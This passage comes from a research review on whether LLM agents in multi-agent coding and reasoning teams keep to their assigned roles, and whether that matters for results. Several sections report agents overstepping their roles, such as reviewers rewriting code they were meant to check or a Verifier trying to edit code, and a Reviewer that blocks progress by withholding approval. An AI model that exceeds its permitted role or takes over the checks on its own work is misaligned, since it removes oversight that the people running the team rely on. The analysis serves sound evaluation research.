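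Kim and colleagues also compared the separated team with a single agent that had every permission. On 155 tasks with Gemini-3 Flash, the team scored 0.5 points higher on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the tasks are divided into fifths by the single agent's score, the team scored 15.7 points higher in the lowest fifth and between 6.8 and 10.1 points lower in each of the top three. Part of that pattern would appear even if the team were no different from the single agent, because some of the lowest scores are bad luck and any second attempt would tend to improve on them.

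Teams have a larger advantage in the published runs, mostly because single agents often did not write the file with the final verdict, and the default grader counts a missing file as a failure. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed runs by six models on 28 tasks, in which teams passed 35.4% of the time and fully informed single agents 15.9%. Without the penalty for a missing file, the rates were 36.0% and 31.1%, and the difference was no longer significant.

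### Going back to the faulty step

If a violation has spoiled a run, a developer can restart the run or try to repair it from the point where it went wrong. Luan and colleagues compared these options on their 536 failed web tasks. One targeted repair attempt per task succeeded on 108 tasks (20.15%), while up to three complete reruns per task succeeded on 37 (6.90%).

One system records every response from the model and the tools. It uses fixed rules to check each step for signs of trouble, such as a repeated action or an ignored error, and a language model confirms or rejects what it finds. When the evidence is strong enough, the system stops the run and uses the recorded responses to rebuild it up to the suspicious step. It then tells the agent what looked wrong and lets the run continue live from that point.

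Going back to an earlier step is not enough by itself. Returning to a random step with a general instruction to check it rescued only 3.73% of runs, and returning to the last step rescued 1.31%. The random repairs differed in both the choice of step and the information in the instruction, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

The complete reruns may have been a weak comparison. For CrewAI, the researchers must have made at least 538 attempts, because 177 of the 184 failures were never rescued and got three attempts each, and the other seven got at least one. But they recorded only 254 calls to the model, so either many calls are missing from the log or many attempts ended before the model answered once. The prompt for the reruns also asked for just the final answer and a note on what evidence would be needed, which does little to encourage agents to search the web.

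The four categories the repairs are based on don't include role violations, so the 20% doesn't show how many role violations the method could fix. The method would have one advantage over Yang and colleagues' judge in fixing them. The judge puts the faulty response back into the agent's prompt for the retry, while going back to an earlier step removes that response from the conversation and gives the agent only a short description of what went wrong.

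## Does keeping agents in their roles make the team succeed more often?

Agents can overstep their roles less often and still write bad programs, so researchers have to look at the team's results as well as its role violations to learn whether the remedies are worth using. The simplest way is to check whether violations are more common in failed runs than in successful ones.

### Faults in successful and failed runs

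Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, without telling o1 which runs had succeeded. In both systems, the rate of role violations (mode 1.2) was 0.0% among successes and failures alike. The percentages for other modes are consistent with 10 successful and 20 failed runs of ChatDev, and 12 successful and 18 failed runs of MetaGPT. If those counts are right, there were no role violations in 22 successes and 38 failures, but the true rate could still be as high as 13% in successful runs or 8% in failed ones. These results therefore can't show whether role violations make failure more likely.

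Comparing failed and successful runs gives weak evidence even about the failure modes that did occur. Cemri and colleagues describe two modes as especially damaging because they appeared almost exclusively in failed runs. One, being unaware of termination conditions, occurred in four of the 38 failures and none of the 22 successes, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.29). The other, information withholding, occurred in two failures. In MetaGPT, disobeying the task specification was more common in successes (four of 12) than in failures (three of 18).

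Sebin and colleagues compared successful and failed runs in their 310 traces of IT operations. They call a failure mode fatal if it is strongly associated with failed runs, and non-fatal if agents often recover from it.

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Fatal | 1.4 loss of conversation history; 1.5 unaware of termination conditions; 2.2 fail to ask for clarification; 2.3 task derailment; 3.1 premature termination |
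| Non-fatal | 1.3 step repetition; 2.6 reasoning-action mismatch; 3.3 incorrect verification |

Role violations are in neither group, which is unsurprising because the agent apparently had no teammates. The grouping is also inconsistent. Elsewhere in the article, Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the most prominent fatal flaw, 52% more common in Gemini-3-Flash's failed traces than in its successful ones. They also list reasoning-action mismatch as fatal, as does an earlier post on the same experiment by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025).

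"Fatal" here means only that a failure mode and task failure tend to occur together. Premature termination almost describes failure itself, because an agent that stops before finding the cause of an outage has not done the task. Step repetition occurred in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs, and checking the same measurement twice is often sensible.

Many successful runs contain faults. *MASIF* (2026) looked for faults such as failed tool calls, wrong actions and misunderstandings of the task or role. It found at least one in 54.3% of 258 successful runs and 75.2% of 1,570 failed ones.

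A label also doesn't show where a failure began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) assigned MAST modes to runs whose errors it had traced to their origin, and each mode covered four to 11 kinds of origin. Incorrect verification, for instance, included a verifier that approved an invented fact and one that approved a solution to the wrong task after a faulty handoff. Even a strong association between mode 1.2 and failure wouldn't show whether the role violation caused the failure.

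### Worse programs and longer runs

Yang and colleagues found that overstepping was associated with worse results in ChatDev on Qwen2.5-7B. Tasks with overstepping had a 20.75% lower quality score than the other tasks and took 86.24% longer.

The quality score is the average of three measures that ChatDev's developers introduced:

- Completeness is the share of programs without placeholders, such as a "TODO" where code should be.
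- Executability is the share of programs that compile and can run.
- Consistency is the cosine similarity between a vector for the request and a vector for the code.

None of these measures tests whether the program does what the user asked. ChatDev's program about cultural facts only printed a greeting, but if it ran and had no placeholders, it would get full marks on the first two. With a similarity of 0.7, its total would be 0.9, well above ChatDev's average on that model. A chess game that allows illegal moves could score just as high.

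Harder tasks could explain both the lower quality and the longer runs. A difficult request takes more discussion and revision, which gives agents more opportunities to overstep their roles. It is also more likely to result in an incomplete or broken program.

Task difficulty alone could explain why tasks with overstepping score lower and take longer. In a hypothetical example, half the tasks are easy, half are hard, and overstepping has no effect on score or time. Agents overstep in 15% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones. Easy tasks score 0.91 and take 150 seconds, while hard ones score 0.60 and take 532 seconds. Overstepping would then occur in 42.5% of tasks, and those tasks would score 21% lower and take 86% longer than the rest, almost exactly as Yang and colleagues found.

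The best available check doesn't support such a large difference between easy and hard tasks. On SWE-Dev, Zhou and colleagues reported overstepping in 43.0% of easy cases and 49.7% of hard ones for Qwen, and in 45.2% of easy cases and 41.6% of hard ones for Llama. If difficulty had a similarly small effect on SRDD, it could explain very little of the gap. But SWE-Dev's two difficulty levels may not capture what makes a program hard for ChatDev, and Zhou and colleagues looked at the CEO and the CPO, who talk before anyone has written code.

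Poor work can also lead an agent to overstep its role. In the cultural facts run, the reviewer rewrote the program because the programmer had left out the facts. The program was already bad, so a low score on a task like this is partly due to the poor work that led to the overstepping, not to the overstepping itself.

At least some of the extra time must be a real effect, since a reviewer that writes a whole program uses more tokens than one that writes a comment.

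### Did quality rise when overstepping fell?

Tests of the remedies provide better evidence than these comparisons, because the researchers ran the same tasks with and without the remedies. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the CEO and CPO agents and then ran ChatDev on SRDD. The table shows their scores multiplied by 100.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
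| Tasks with overstepping | 81.3% | 15.5% | 62.3% | 0% |
| Completeness | 70.0 | 72.7 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| Executability | 97.1 | 95.6 | 82.4 | 87.2 |
| Consistency | 35.9 | 38.9 | 32.2 | 39.4 |
| Quality | 67.7 | 69.1 | 61.7 | 67.6 |

Overstepping fell by 65.8 percentage points with Qwen and 62.3 with Llama, but quality rose by 5.9 points with Llama and only 1.4 with Qwen. (Llama's three scores before training average 61.9, not the 61.7 that Zhou and colleagues report, so its gain was probably 5.7.) If overstepping were the main limit on quality, such similar reductions should have produced more similar gains.

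With Qwen, about 18 fewer of the 1,200 programs ran after training. The average still rose because completeness and consistency improved, and the score gives each of them the same weight as the share of programs that run. Zhou and colleagues call this score the "task success rate" in their abstract, which makes the result sound more practical than it is.

Llama may have gained more because it was trained entirely on conversations produced by Qwen, whose ChatDev programs ran far more often. Training Llama on Qwen conversations chosen without regard to roles would separate this effect from that of role adherence, but the researchers report no such test. They also report no SRDD results for fine-tuning without the role clarity penalty, so the gains can't be attributed to the penalty.

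Yang and colleagues' comparison of remedies has more conditions. This table pairs the overstepping rates with the quality scores, again multiplied by 100.

| Remedy | ChatDev on Qwen: overstepping | Quality | MetaGPT on Llama: overstepping | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.67% | 75.5 | 25.33% | 68.5 |
| Examples in the prompt | 25.92% | 81.3 | 18.75% | 72.4 |
| Judge and second draft | 15.25% | 81.1 | 15.33% | 74.5 |
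| Fine-tuning | 11.50% | 83.0 | 19.33% | 72.2 |
| Dynamic steering | 7.75% | 83.8 | 7.83% | 76.1 |
| Constant steering | 5.92% | 82.1 | 6.75% | 74.2 |

Across both systems and both models, dynamic steering raised quality by 10.0% to 11.1%, or 6.8 to 8.3 points. In MetaGPT on Llama, each lower rate of overstepping in the first five conditions came with a higher quality score, as one would expect if overstepping lowered quality. This is the best support for a causal effect in either study.

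ChatDev on Qwen fits this pattern less well. Overstepping occurred in about 128 fewer tasks with the judge than with the examples, but quality was practically the same. In both systems, constant steering led to less overstepping than dynamic steering but scored almost two points lower. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the meaningless text that constant steering sometimes produces. Evidently, a method can prevent role violations by making an agent worse at its own job.

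Steering also seems to do more than prevent overstepping. If the 20.75% gap in score and the 86.24% gap in time come from the same run of 1,200 tasks, ChatDev's tasks without overstepping scored about 82.9 and took about 250 seconds, while those with it scored about 65.7 and took about 465. Even if overstepping caused the whole difference, eliminating it could only bring the averages to about 82.9 and 250 seconds. With dynamic steering, the averages were 83.8 and 211 seconds, even though agents still overstepped in 7.75% of tasks.

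The extra point of quality could be chance, but the extra 39 seconds saved per task is less likely to be. Steering adds the average effect of the role text, which may make replies shorter and more focused even when the agent would have stayed in its role anyway. Fine-tuning also did slightly better than the same limits, with a quality score of 83.0 and 228 seconds per task. Some of the improvement with both methods is therefore probably unrelated to role violations.

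Consistency also accounts for half or more of the gain from dynamic steering in three of the four combinations of system and model. The consistency score depends heavily on how researchers turn text into vectors. Yang and colleagues report a consistency of 69.3 for the original ChatDev on Qwen, while Zhou and colleagues report 35.9 on the same tasks.

Neither study scored the teams' programs with SWE-Dev's developer-written tests, which check whether each feature works and would have been a better measure. TeamBench does use a fixed test of the finished work. There, enforcing permissions cut the Verifier's attempts to edit code by 72%, but the pass rate barely changed.

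### A team without roles

In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) tested whether dividing labour helps at all. They had a team of three agents, a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer, work on competition mathematics and college science. All three ran on the same model. For comparison, they gave all three agents the same prompt, which told them only that they were solving the problem together. The number of agents, their order and the six-round limit stayed the same.

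When the Reviewer (or the third agent, in the team without roles) approved an answer, an evaluator that knew the solution marked the answer right or wrong, and returned a hint if it was wrong. The table shows the model gemma-4's results on 1,600 math problems.

| | With roles | Without roles |
|---|---|---|
| First rounds in which all three agents gave their own answer | 0% | 97.4% |
| Wrong first answers later corrected | 22.2% | 60.9% |
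| Answers submitted per run with a wrong first answer | 1.27 | 3.20 |
| Problems solved in the end | 84.6% | 92.1% |

Without roles, the division of labour almost disappeared, but the first answers were just as accurate. Llama-3.3's accuracy also differed little, and gpt-oss-120b's was five points higher without roles. The team without roles then corrected more of its mistakes in mathematics with all three models, and in science with both models tested.

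Much of this is due to the Reviewer, which often refused to approve an answer, so the team received fewer hints. In 84 of the 316 gemma-4 runs with a wrong first answer, it never approved anything. Yang, Thakur and colleagues then kept the role prompts but submitted an answer after every round, regardless of the Reviewer's decision. On the 400 problems tested, the share of wrong first answers that the team corrected rose from 19.8% to 61.3%. They ran this test only once, on one model, but the effect is large. An agent that stays in its role can make the team less successful if the role gives it too much control.

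Forcing agents to keep to their roles didn't clearly help either. In another version, the Planner's message format had no field for a final answer, so it couldn't give one. Accuracy fell by 2.25 points for gemma-4 and 0.5 for gpt-oss-120b, and rose by 1.75 for Llama-3.3, but only gemma-4's loss was statistically significant. Between 8% and 17% of these runs never finished because agents kept producing messages in the wrong format. Without those runs, all three models appear to improve, but that comparison ignores failures that occurred under the restriction.

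These results may not extend to software. A model can solve a mathematics problem in one reply, but a large program may need to be divided among agents. Few teams have an evaluator that knows the answer, and a cautious Reviewer is more useful without one. The experiment also removed the roles instead of having agents break them. But where dividing the work doesn't improve accuracy, agents that break their roles are unlikely to reduce it.

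### When does it matter who does the work?

Overstepping a role is often harmless when every agent runs on the same model. If ChatDev's reviewer had not written the code, the programmer, which has the same abilities, would have had to write something similar. The main drawback is duplicated work, and possibly confusion about which version is current.

Stepping outside a role can even be useful if the assigned agent is missing information or has made a mistake. HyperAgent's Navigator found a workaround that could have helped the Planner. TeamBench's Executor received such a short brief that it probably had to do some planning. Yang, Thakur and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss-120b did better without roles because three agents solving the whole problem had three chances to find the answer, though they didn't test this.

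The danger is greater when an agent takes over work that it is supposed to check. Suppose 40 of 100 programs have a serious bug and the reviewer notices half of them. If the programmer then fixes those, 20 bad programs remain. If the reviewer instead rewrites all 100 programs and makes mistakes as often as the programmer, there are still 40 bad programs, and nobody has reviewed any of the new code.

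How much a team loses without a check depends on how good the check was. In a TeamBench experiment on 155 tasks, Kim and colleagues removed the Verifier and the average score rose by 5.5 points, because its verdicts were so unreliable. A competent reviewer would be worth protecting, especially where approval leads to something hard to reverse, such as a payment or a software release. Scores averaged over small programs are a poor measure of the harm a wrong approval could do in those cases.

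### How to isolate the effect

The experiments so far change too many things at once. Steering, fine-tuning and new prompts affect everything an agent writes, including replies that would have stayed in role. A cleaner experiment would change only the violation:

1. Run ChatDev on SWE-Dev tasks, with a judge checking each reply for overstepping.
2. At the first violation, save the complete state of the run.
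3. Continue from that state in three versions. The first keeps the reply as it was, the second removes only the part that does another agent's job, and the third rewords the reply but leaves the overstepping in.
4. Give each version the same number of further model calls, and repeat it several times.
5. Score the finished programs with the developers' tests.

All three versions share the same task and the same earlier mistakes, so difficulty can't explain a difference between them. The reworded version shows the effect of editing alone. Comparing the versions separately for the reviewer's violations and for those of the CEO and CPO would show whether losing a check is worse than duplicating work.

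The experiment is feasible. If the program passed in one version and failed in the other in 30% of cases, researchers would need about 940 saved violations for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in pass rates. ChatDev has violations in roughly 43% of tasks, so collecting that many would take about 2,200 tasks, slightly more than the 2,000 that Yang and colleagues ran to prepare their steering method.

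Researchers could also add role violations to runs that had succeeded. *Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for all 14 MAST failure modes by changing an agent's prompt or replacing its reply. The resulting collection of 9,533 failed runs contains 1,824 added role violations. But it includes only runs that failed after the change, with an average of 2.6 added errors each, so it can't show how often a role violation alone makes a run fail. To measure that, researchers would need to add one violation at a time and keep the runs that still succeeded. They would also need to replace some replies with harmless ones, to see how often the replacement itself causes a failure.

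In either experiment, the agents must keep the same access to information. Yang, Thakur and colleagues showed that a difference in access can make roles seem to help. In one version of their team without roles, the shared prompt left out the evaluator's feedback, and gemma-4 corrected only 5.1% of its wrong first answers, compared with 22.2% for the team with roles. When the feedback was restored and nothing else changed, the team without roles corrected 60.9%.
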